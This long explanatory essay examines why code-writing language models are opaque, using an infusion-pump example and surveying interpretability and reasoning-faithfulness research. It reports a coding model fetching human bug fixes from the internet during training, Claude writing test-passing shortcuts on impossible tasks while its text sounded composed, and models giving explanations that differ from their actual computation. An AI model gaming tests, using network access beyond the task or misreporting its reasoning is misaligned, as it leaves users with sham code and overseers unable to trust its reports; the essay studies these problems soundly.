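# The black-box problem in code-generating language models and why it matters in safety-critical software

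## How a language model writes code, and why no reasons come with it

A code-generating model is a language model that writes program code from a request in ordinary language or from existing code. A coding agent is such a model that can also run tools over many steps, including search, tests and a compiler. Both are black boxes, because a person can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the working in between. Fortune (2025) reported that even the researchers who build language models cannot tell exactly how a model arrives at a given response.

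This may matter little in an app for sorting holiday photos, but it matters a good deal in safety-critical software, which can kill or injure people if it fails. Examples include programs that help fly aircraft or control the dose of a drug. Banking and trading software raises much the same difficulty because, although it seldom hurts anyone physically, its failures can cost enormous sums. In all these fields, people have to ask whether the code is right and whether anyone can explain why it is written as it is. A reason for code is the requirement, assumption or design choice that provides this explanation. Code can be right without anyone knowing its reasons, and good documentation doesn't guarantee that it is right.

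Models now write a large share of new code, though the figure depends on what one counts. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, respondents said that agents had fully written about 47% of their recent work code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect AI-written functions in public code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Google's figure for its own new code was 75% in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share is far lower in public records. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 308,354 changes to important open-source packages, and only about 4% of them carry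 a declaration of AI use. Either these projects use little AI or their contributors seldom declare it, and the count doesn't show which. AI use is lower in C and C++, in which programmers write much of the software inside physical devices. Developers who mainly use these languages still write 38% of their code by hand, by JetBrains' figures.

### From request to code

Take an invented case. A hospital engineer asks a model for a routine that sets an infusion pump, the machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Doctors prescribe the drug in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, while the pump needs a rate in millilitres per hour:

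rate = dose × weight × 60 / (concentration × 1000)

The 60 converts minutes to hours and the 1000 converts milligrams to micrograms. A patient of 80 kg on 5 micrograms per kg per minute needs 24,000 micrograms an hour. At 1.6 mg/ml, each millilitre holds 1,600 micrograms, so the pump should run at 15 ml/h. The model produces this:

```python
def rate_ml_per_h(dose, weight, conc):
    rate = dose * weight * 60 / (conc * 1000)
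    return min(rate, 999)
```

The last line returns the calculated rate or 999, whichever is smaller. The engineer did not ask for an upper limit, and the routine gives no warning when it applies one.

To see how a 999 can get into the code, start with the text of the request. Software cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model turns the tokens into numbers and, after many layers of arithmetic, computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

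p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The user or the developer sets *T*, the "temperature". The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text, so the model writes code from left to right, one token at a time.

Suppose that after the word `return` the model gives `rate` a probability of 0.75, `min` 0.20 and `round` 0.05, with *T* at 1. About one run in five will then start to write a cap. Lowering *T* to 0.5 in effect squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which reduces `min` to about 0.07, or one run in fifteen. So in this toy case, whether the pump's rate is capped depends on a random draw.

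The probabilities come from training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a coding model on trillions of tokens, about 600 billion of which came from entire software projects. At this stage, the model's task is mostly to predict the next token of an existing text. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a human author typed `min` and the model had given it a probability of 0.20, the penalty is 1.61; at 0.75, it would be 0.29. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the total penalty.

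A later stage of training uses rewards. The model writes a whole program, a computer runs it against tests, and training makes the choices in successful programs more likely. For one part of this training, the Qwen developers had models write candidate tests too, and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most.

A coding agent runs the same cycle, but it also reads files, runs the tests, and adds the error messages to the text it predicts from. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for justice and security, traces the development from autocomplete tools to these agents, which can carry out a multi-step task without a new instruction at each step.

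### Where the reasons drop out

Nothing in this training requires the model to give reasons for its code. Next-token training scores the model against what a human typed, and `min(rate, 999)` gets the same score whether its original author consulted a pump manual or copied the line from a forum. Reinforcement learning rewards don't require reasons either. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) combines five rewards: whether software can extract the code from the model's answer, whether the code parses, how closely it resembles a known solution, what an automatic checker finds wrong with it, and how many tests it passes. None of the five gives credit for a reason. Zhao (2026) points out in *Why Code, Why Now* that a plain pass-or-fail reward is a single bit, which shows that a program failed but not where or why.

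An episode from the Qwen training shows how little such a reward depends on the route to a solution. The developers had set the model to repair bugs in real projects, and had removed the later versions that contained the human repairs. As training went on, the model began to use network commands to fetch those repairs from the internet. Copied repairs pass tests perfectly well. The developers had to add a rule that blocked the commands. (Other stages of the training did reward text for accuracy, usefulness and style, so explanations do get some training. A judge who reads an explanation can tell whether it is accurate about the code. Whether it matches what produced the code is beyond the judge's view.)

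One might hope that models absorb reasons from the human code they learn from. Most of those reasons were never in the code. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, searched for the reasons behind 63 changes to five popular open-source Java projects. The changes date from 2021 or earlier, before models wrote much code. For each one the researchers read the message that came with it, the related discussions and reviews, and the comments in the code:

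| What the documents recorded | Changes, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Goal: what the change was meant to achieve | 61 |
| Need: why anyone wanted it | 34 |
| Alternatives that developers had considered | 9 |
| Constraints on the solution | 0 |

A pump's top speed would belong in the last row. Only 3 of 68 sets of code comments gave any reason for the code, even a bare goal. One change to a networking library came with the message "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN is a feature of encrypted connections). The reason for the change was a bug in a version of Android that could crash the program, but a reader could learn this only from a comment on the surrounding code and two long discussion threads.

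Models do see some of those threads. The Qwen training data include proposed changes with their descriptions, linked bug reports and code reviews, so a model can learn what reasons for a speed limit usually sound like. It can then write a plausible reason for a speed limit, but what it has learned doesn't supply the actual reason for this particular one.

Finding the reason by examining the computation is difficult, partly because of its size. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The pump routine is roughly forty tokens long, so generating its three lines takes something like a hundred billion multiplications. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Whoever holds the model can print out every parameter and every activation (a number the model computes while processing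 a text), but none of these numbers comes with a label such as "pump limit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that its Claude models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Interpretability research tries to close this gap by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computation.

The remaining option is to ask the model why it chose 999 as the cap. It may well reply that this is the pump's maximum rate. But it generates that reply the same way it generated the code, token by token, as a likely continuation of a conversation that now contains the cap and a question about it. The model has no log of the original choice to look up. Many models also write a chain of thought before the code, which can influence the code that follows from it. Both the chain of thought and the later reply are stated reasoning.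 Only experiments can settle whether stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output.

### Three things people call a black box

The phrase "black box" covers three separate conditions, and curing one leaves the other two in place.

The simplest condition is closed access. A company sells the use of a model but keeps the model itself on its own servers, so outsiders cannot examine it. Some developers publish the parameters of their models, which are then called "open-weight". But *K2-Horizon* (2026) observes that these developers rarely release the training data, intermediate versions or decisions behind their models. K2-Horizon itself is a family of six models whose makers aim for openness at every stage from first training to deployment. Such openness completely removes the condition of closed access.

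It helps much less when no one can follow the mechanism. Anthropic has every number in its own models and every file they learned from, and it still called their strategies inscrutable. Progress in interpretability would help here.

Code may also lack any record of its purpose, a problem that is not specific to neural networks. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this "intent debt", meaning that the goals, constraints and rationale that should guide a system are missing from every document a person or an AI tool could consult. Storey describes a team of students who were building a product quickly and got stuck in week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but a closer look showed that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Human programmers have always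 left some of their intent unrecorded, but the names and structure they chose used to convey part of it. In generated code, the model produces those too. The remedy is for people to record their reasons when they make decisions, because recovering them later is hard and sometimes impossible.

Understanding a model is different from having reasons for the code it writes. Engineers could understand a model thoroughly and still have no record of what its code is for, and a careful engineer could document the reasons in full for code from a closed model that is hard to understand.

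A student could follow the three-line pump routine, so the code itself is not a black box in any of these senses. The model that wrote it and the rationale behind it are opaque. Generated code is therefore quite different from a neural network that controls a pump directly, which would contain no `min(rate, 999)` for anyone to find.

### Why a compiler is different

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for the processor. Programmers already ship those instructions, though hardly anyone reads them or asks for the reasons behind them. A code-generating model differs from a compiler, although the two can seem alike.

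The comparison fails first on rules. People wrote the rules that a compiler applies, and an engineer can look up a rule and check an instruction against it. When a compiler has a bug, an engineer can find the faulty rule, correct it and work out which other programs it has damaged. There is no such rule behind the 999. Zhao ranks tasks by how firmly a machine can check the results, and puts type checking and compilation at the top because the check on each output is immediate and certain. Testing a program ranks one level lower, because tests can reveal errors but can't prove a program correct.

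Compilers are also designed to be repeatable, so the same source and settings should give the same instructions. Models usually are not repeatable. In *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair* (Pasquale, Sabetta and colleagues, 2025), the software researcher Péter Hegedűs names this as a major obstacle to reproducing a model's bug fixes. The difference is easy to overstate, though, because an operator can remove the sampling by always taking the most likely token. The cap would then appear every time or never, but the code would still come with no reason for it.

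More importantly, source code already specifies what the program must do, and the compiler has to preserve it, whereas a request in English leaves most of that open. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) distinguish high-level requirements, which express the intent of a system, from derived requirements, which result from design decisions on the way to the code. They note that a model given only the intent has to derive the lower-level requirements implicitly before it can write any code. The cap on the pump rate is one such requirement, derived by the model rather than by a person.

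### What a recorded reason would add

The 999 might be the top speed of a common pump, taken from manuals in the model's training data. It might come from an example whose author wanted a number that fits a three-digit display, or from tests that rejected anything larger. Any of these origins would produce the same line of code, and nobody can tell which is the true one.

At the original concentration, the cap never affects the 80 kg patient, because the dose would have to reach 333 micrograms per kg per minute. A test with that patient's figures therefore passes with or without the cap. But if the drug comes in a very dilute bag, at 0.02 mg/ml, the formula gives 1,200 ml/h, the pump delivers 999, and the patient gets about 17% less than the doctor ordered, without warning. A unit error is worse. If a nurse enters the original concentration in grams, as 0.0016, the formula gives 15,000 ml/h,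 which is so high that someone would probably notice. The cap changes it to 999, which looks like a plausible setting but is about 67 times the correct rate.

Suppose instead that a human engineer had written the line and left a note: "999 ml/h is the maximum for this pump, see manual; above it, warn the nurse." A reviewer can check the number against the manual and will also see that the warning is missing. If a maintainer later moves the routine to a smaller pump with a maximum of 200 ml/h, they will know from the note that the number has to change and where to find the new one. Without the note, they can't tell whether the cap is a safety limit or was put there by accident, so they don't know whether to keep it. After an overdose, an investigator would otherwise have only the line of code. With the note, they can tell a bad decision from a sound one that was carried out badly, and can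 look for other products that share the fault.

Human engineers often leave no such note, as the empty row for constraints in Sun and colleagues' count shows. But a person chose the number, and for some years a colleague can ask that person why, though they may have forgotten or may misremember.

Safety engineers try not to depend on memory. They start from a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and then check that the program meets it, which is called verification. If the specification for the pump routine is the formula alone, the routine violates it for every rate above 999. A few ordinary tests could easily miss this, but an attempt at a formal proof, a machine-checked demonstration that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, would reveal it. Someone would then need to know the reason for the cap to decide whether the cap or the specification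 is wrong.

Tests and proofs are product evidence, which comes from the finished code. Process evidence comes from how people made the code, and includes reviews, recorded decisions and tools that engineers have shown a regulator they can rely on. Engineers can gather as much product evidence as they want for generated code, and some hold that no other kind should count. Process evidence is harder to get. It includes traceability, which means recorded links from each requirement to the code that meets it, and from each piece of code back to a requirement. In the pump routine, the formula has a requirement to link to but the 999 does not.

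## What researchers find when they look inside code-writing models

Anyone with access to a model's parameters can try to find out where the pump routine's 999 came from by examining the computation that produced it. This kind of research on code is new, and most of it uses small models and short Python exercises. Much of it looks for a signal in the activations that indicates whether a program will be correct. A smaller part traces how a model arrives at a particular token, which comes closer to explaining why the model wrote the code it did.

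### Why a single neuron is hard to read

A neuron is a unit in a model's layers that computes a single number. Researchers can study a neuron by collecting the texts that make its number large and looking for what they share, but often the texts have nothing in common. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text.

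The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts (Sawant and Krejčí, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026).

Suppose a model has two neurons to represent three concepts: loops, quotation marks and dates. It can represent loops with the values (1, 0), quotation marks with (−0.5, 0.87) and dates with (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first neuron fits a quotation mark and a date equally well, so a researcher needs both neurons to tell which it is. This encoding works as long as few concepts come up at once, but a quotation mark and a date together add up to (−1, 0), which matches neither.

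A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It breaks the activations into many separate features, with few of them active at once. Call the list of activations at some point in the model *x*. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature:

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

In plain words, each feature takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. JumpReLU keeps the result if it exceeds the feature's own threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

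x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

Every feature has a direction, which is its own pattern across the neurons. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds them all up. Training reduces this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second adds a penalty, λ, for every feature in use. In the toy model, three features would be enough, one per concept. The autoencoders that Tahimic and Cheng used have about eight times as many features as there are activations to explain.

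The autoencoder's training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so people label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them or the tokens they make more likely, and the labels can be wrong. The autoencoder may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with one common type of neuron as with autoencoder features. Even if they are right, someone still has to work out what each neuron means.

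### Predicting wrong programs

Tahimic and Cheng applied this tool to Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, and to MBPP, a set of about a thousand basic Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem description, three tests, and a comment line to start the model writing. They set the temperature to 0 and counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests. They read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds, and the rest to measure results.

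Tahimic and Cheng searched all 26 layers and picked the feature whose strength best distinguished prompts that led to wrong programs. It caught 98.5% of the wrong programs (its recall), and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong (its precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.821. They call this reliable error detection and suggest using the feature to flag code for developers to review.

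The claim doesn't survive a look at the base rate. Gemma-2-2b passed only 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs were wrong. An alarm that flags everything, without looking at the model at all, does as well:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error feature | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Flag every program as wrong | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| "Correct" feature | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
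| Accept every program as right | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.460 |

Out of 1,000 programs, 701 would be wrong and 299 right. The error feature would flag about 982 of them, including some 292 of the right ones. A developer would be spared the review of 18 programs, and about 11 of those would be wrong. (This assumes that the pass rate was the same in the part of the data used for measurement. A difference of a point or so would barely change the result.)

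Tahimic and Cheng also looked for a feature that predicts correct programs, and they regard its F1 of 0.504 as a failure. They conclude that models represent errors clearly but have no matching representation of correctness. That conclusion seems doubtful, because the "correct" feature beats its trivial baseline in the table by more than the error feature does. Most of the gap between the error feature's F1 of 0.821 and the "correct" feature's 0.504 comes from wrong programs being more common than correct ones.

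AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, is a better measure for this purpose. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both features scored about 0.6, which is better than chance but far too low for them to serve as an alarm.

Two further results that seem to support the alarm have the same weakness. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1.4, the error feature's F1 rose to 0.986. But a small model writes more bad programs at a high temperature, and if 97% of its programs failed, flagging all of them would also score 0.986. In a version of Gemma trained further to follow instructions, which solved 38.4% of the problems, the feature scored 0.772, while flagging every program would score 0.762.

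### Changing the signal

A feature can go along with failure without causing it. Researchers test for a cause by steering, which means adding a feature's direction *d* to the activations while the model is writing:

x_steered = x + α · d

Tahimic and Cheng chose a feature that was active 22 percentage points more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. With α, the strength of the steering, set to 29, steering fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. One of the repaired programs was supposed to count the characters in a string. It returned zero for every character before steering and counted them correctly afterward.

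The feature influences the code, but steering with it would make the model worse. Out of 1,000 programs, steering would fix about 28 and break about 44, lowering the pass rate from 29.9% to roughly 28%. Tahimic and Cheng propose avoiding this damage by steering only when the error feature flags a program. But it flags about 98% of programs, including nearly all the correct ones, so this would be much the same as steering every time.

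They also removed the direction altogether by editing the parameters so that no layer could write along it. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been right, whereas removing a control feature unrelated to correctness broke 19.0%. The large difference is good evidence that the model needs this direction, but it is less clear what the model needs it for. The edited model tended to produce comments about the task, or nothing at all, and the feature mainly raises the probability of spaces, tabs and comments. A direction that the model needs in order to write any code would give the same result as one that represents correct code. The 19.0% figure is also worrying, because it means that the method itself does a good deal of damage. Removing the corresponding "incorrect" direction fixed only 2.2% of wrong programs, fewer than the control's 5.5%.

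### Larger models and better probes

A single feature might be too narrow to examine on its own. A linear probe instead computes one score from a weighted sum of all the activations at a chosen point in the model. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) took pairs of right and wrong programs for the same task, found the direction that best separated them in each of four open-weight models, and used it to rank new programs without running them. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, picking the top-ranked program improved the pass rate by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for the best existing ranking tool. The direction also ranked programs better than the models' own token probabilities or their stated confidence.

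The gain depends heavily on where the training examples come from. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested 576 combinations of model, prompt wording, data and method on the same four models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe had to pick the right program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use outside software libraries, the probe averaged 52% when trained on other BigCodeBench tasks. Its average fell to 35% when trained on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, and to 22%, no better than guessing, when trained on tasks generated by a language model.

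The researchers then tried to isolate correctness by fitting the probe on pairs of programs that differed only by one planted bug. This probe detected new planted bugs in BigCodeBench solutions with 83.3% accuracy, but its accuracy was 19.6% when it was used to choose among independently written programs. The signal it detected was specific to planted bugs. A manufacturer who wanted to use such a probe on pump software would have to fit and check it on many examples of pump software already known to be right or wrong.

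Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, reports a much stronger signal. A probe on Qwen3-4B, read at the last token of the prompt as in the Gemma experiment, predicted whether the program the model was about to write would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after controlling for length. But the 444 problems ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, so a probe that detected only how hard a problem looked could score very well. Such a probe would be useful for deciding which tasks to give a model, but would give a reviewer no information about a particular program.

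Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), controlled for difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same problem. They studied six diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a partly blank program instead of writing it from left to right. The largest has 102 billion parameters, roughly forty times as many as Gemma-2-2b. In all six, a probe ranked passing attempts above failing ones more often than chance, with scores from about 0.68 to 0.82. In DiffuCoder, which has about 7 billion parameters, the probe still scored 0.67 when right and wrong programs differed by as little as `<` versus `<=`. This is fairly good evidence that models compute something related to correctness, not just to style.

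However, the probe adds little to a simpler measure, the model's own confidence, which is calculated from the probabilities it gives to its tokens and did about as well. In DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and the best measure of confidence 0.838, on only 19 problems. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence 0.703. Steering also failed to improve DiffuCoder's code. Pushing the model towards "pass" lowered its pass rate from 43.3% to 38.8%, and pushing it towards "fail" lowered it to 29.8%. Miglani and colleagues suggest that one direction is too coarse to repair code, because one program may need a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm.

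For a commercial model, the evidence is of another kind. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with coding tasks that had impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers within an unachievable time limit. The model sometimes found a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't solve the problem in general. The researchers had earlier recorded the model's activations on stories about characters with various emotions, and had derived a direction for each emotion. Steering along the direction they labelled "desperate" made the shortcuts more frequent, and steering along "calm" made them rarer. In some cases the text that accompanied a shortcut read as composed and methodical, with no sign of the change inside. (Anthropic had also traced how a Claude model adds two numbers, and its method differed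 from the one it gave when asked.)

This finding matters whether or not the model feels anything. An internal state that appears in neither the request nor the finished code changed how often the code was a sham. This is more useful evidence of a cause than the correctness probes, because the researchers made shortcuts both more and less frequent, and did so in a model that people use for real work. But the finding concerns the rate of shortcuts over a set of tasks, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote a particular line.

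### Circuits that a person can follow

Explaining why a model wrote a particular line of code would require knowing the steps that led to it. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of internal parts and connections that together perform a task. In an ordinary model, nearly every part connects to many others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

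In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with very few internal connections on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights (the parameters that connect one part of the model to another) and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

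The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks that required the model to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. They switched parts off by freezing them at their average value, and required the remaining circuit to give the right token a probability of about 0.86. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

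One task was to close a quotation. A Python string can begin with a single or a double quotation mark and has to end with the same kind. The model does this in two steps:

1. Near the start of the model, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value decides which mark the model writes.

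The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and a person can check each one to see how this model produces this one token.

Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that a model uses to close nested lists. The model decides whether to write one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This kind of knowledge would be useful to a safety engineer because it reveals a fault that routine tests might never have found.

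Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. At that rate, explaining the forty or so tokens in the three-line pump routine would take about forty days. It would probably take longer, because a token like `999` is almost certainly harder to explain than a closing quotation mark.

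The researchers also tried to apply the method to ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a mapping that translated activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark shifted the ordinary model's output. The effect was clear in one task and weaker in another, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

Later work on sparse models has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights in OpenAI's coding model can be explained one at a time, which isn't the case in ordinary models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the circuits differ from what the full model does. This may happen because the search looks for a small set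 of parts that gives the right answers, and nothing forces the set to work as it does inside the whole model. Gao and colleagues did check that removing a circuit's parts from the full model ruins its performance on the task, which shows that the parts matter but not that they work together as the diagram suggests.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a line-by-line account of ordinary models. The researchers studied the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2b using transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a layer does to its input. For each line of code, they graphed which features had contributed to which, then trained a classifier to judge from the graph's shape whether the line was correct. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while measures based on the model's confidence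 were mostly close to 0.5.

These figures are better than those from a single feature, but an inspector would find them hard to use. To catch 95% of the faulty Python lines, the method also has to flag 78% of the sound ones. A classifier trained on C++ scored only 0.53 on Python. Another language model, GPT-4o, labeled which lines were faulty, so the classifier partly learned to reproduce its judgments.

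He and colleagues also give one example of what caused an error. The model had written a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, and had set the upper end of the range with `high = mid`. In that program, this line can make the search run forever. The graph pointed to one feature in the middle layers. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`, which is correct. This is the closest this research comes to explaining why a model wrote a particular wrong line, but it is a single case, and the researchers' name for the feature, "greedy matching", is their own interpretation.

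Graphs of this kind can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model whose workings were known in advance, and showed that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The resulting graph matches the model's behaviour but misrepresents how the model produces it. He and colleagues used a different type of transcoder, so the result may not apply to their graphs, but it is a good reason to test a graph by intervening in the model before relying on it.

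### What a certifier would still lack

Suppose somebody did all this for the pump routine and found the feature that made the model write `min(rate, 999)`. They would have found a cause of that line in one model, for one request. If the same feature was also active on code for three-digit displays, a reviewer would have good reason to distrust the cap.

A certifier, the regulator or independent assessor who decides whether a product may go into use, needs to know whether 999 ml/h is the right limit for this pump. The answer is in the pump's manual and the hospital's requirements, not in any list of activations, so even a complete circuit would not provide the missing traceability.

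Probes could still help as a warning system if someone had measured how often they miss faults in the kind of code under review. None of these studies did so for safety-critical software. A manufacturer would probably have to measure this again for each new model, because a probe fitted to one model's activations is meaningless when applied to another's. With a closed model, the certifier would also have to rely on the seller's account of what the probe showed.

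## Whether a model's stated reasoning matches the code it writes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95. It described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying a 1. Their trace of the computation showed a different method, in which one path estimated the sum while another worked out its exact last digit. If the estimate was in the nineties and the last digit was 5, for example, the answer had to be 95.

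This model didn't use the school method to add 36 and 59, although that method correctly explains why the answer is 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The same could easily happen with code, since programmers have published many explanations of their work.

The mismatch doesn't always occur. When the task required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal signals for a step that the model had also written down, taking the square root of 64. When it required the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers could find no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. (The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so "no trace" is weaker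 than "no calculation".)

### What faithful means

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Reasoning can be true and sensible without being faithful, as the example of the carried 1 shows. Faithful reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer, if the model carries out a bad plan exactly as written.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge the reasoning behind 1,183 answers to questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of the 393 wrong ones. None of the questions involved code. The experts couldn't see inside the models, so their labels are informed guesses based on visible signs, such as skipped steps or an argument built to fit an answer already chosen.

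A more exact definition comes from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They call the request *P*, the reasoning *C* and the answer *A*, and require three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H measures uncertainty, so someone who reads only the reasoning should be able to predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I measures shared information, so once someone has read the reasoning, the request should tell them almost nothing more about the answer.
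- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so altering the reasoning should alter the answer.

Suppose the engineer's request for the pump routine included example tests in which no rate was above 999. The model writes the formula and the cap, but its reasoning covers only the formula. The reasoning isn't sufficient, because nobody who read it would expect a cap. If the example tests led to the cap, they shaped the code without passing through the reasoning, so the reasoning isn't complete. And if someone rewrote the reasoning and the model still wrote the same code, the reasoning wasn't necessary.

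### How to test for it

One approach is to change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as by adding a hint, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Jia and colleagues did this with difficult science questions and kept only the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of them and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, as judged by four language models. The pump engineer could do something similar by deleting the example tests and running the model again at temperature 0. If the cap disappeared, an explanation that credited the pump's manual would be false or at least incomplete. This approach can only detect influences that somebody thought to vary.

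Researchers can also change the reasoning itself and compare the effects. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, on arithmetic problems that included a line such as "A Stanford professor guessed 42". The guess was right 75% of the time. They then altered the guess either in the request or in the model's reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the model's probabilities for the answer:

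score = (shift from reasoning − shift from request) / (shift from reasoning + shift from request)

If changing the reasoning moves the probabilities by 0.1 and changing the request moves them by 0.3, the score is −0.5, which means the answer depends more on the request than on the reasoning. Under ordinary training, the score became more and more negative. The model learned to follow the professor's guess, even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned it.

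Comparing the explanation with the code takes much less work, and any reviewer can do it. It can expose false claims about the code, such as a mention of a safety check that isn't there. But a match says little about whether the explanation reflects how the model produced the code. For example, "The rate is capped at 999 because that is the pump's maximum" fits the code whether the model got the number from a manual or a forum post.

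The most direct test is to compare the model's explanation with its internal mechanism, as in the addition study. This requires access to the model's activations, and Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Checks that exist only in the reasoning

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, compared reasoning with code on a larger scale. They tested four very small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 166 sections from eleven public requirements documents, including those for a password manager, a police case system and a web store. For each section, a model planned up to five C++ functions, then wrote a few steps of reasoning and the code for each one. It did this once when told simply to write C++ and once when told to write secure code, validate inputs and handle memory safely.

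The security instruction raised the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention from 7.1% to 18.1%. The researchers did not detect a larger rise for requirements involving things like passwords and permissions than for the rest. The reasoning also became vaguer, with the share of steps that referred to concrete pieces of code falling from 46.5% to 38.2%. These changes look more like a general cautious tone than thought about particular risks.

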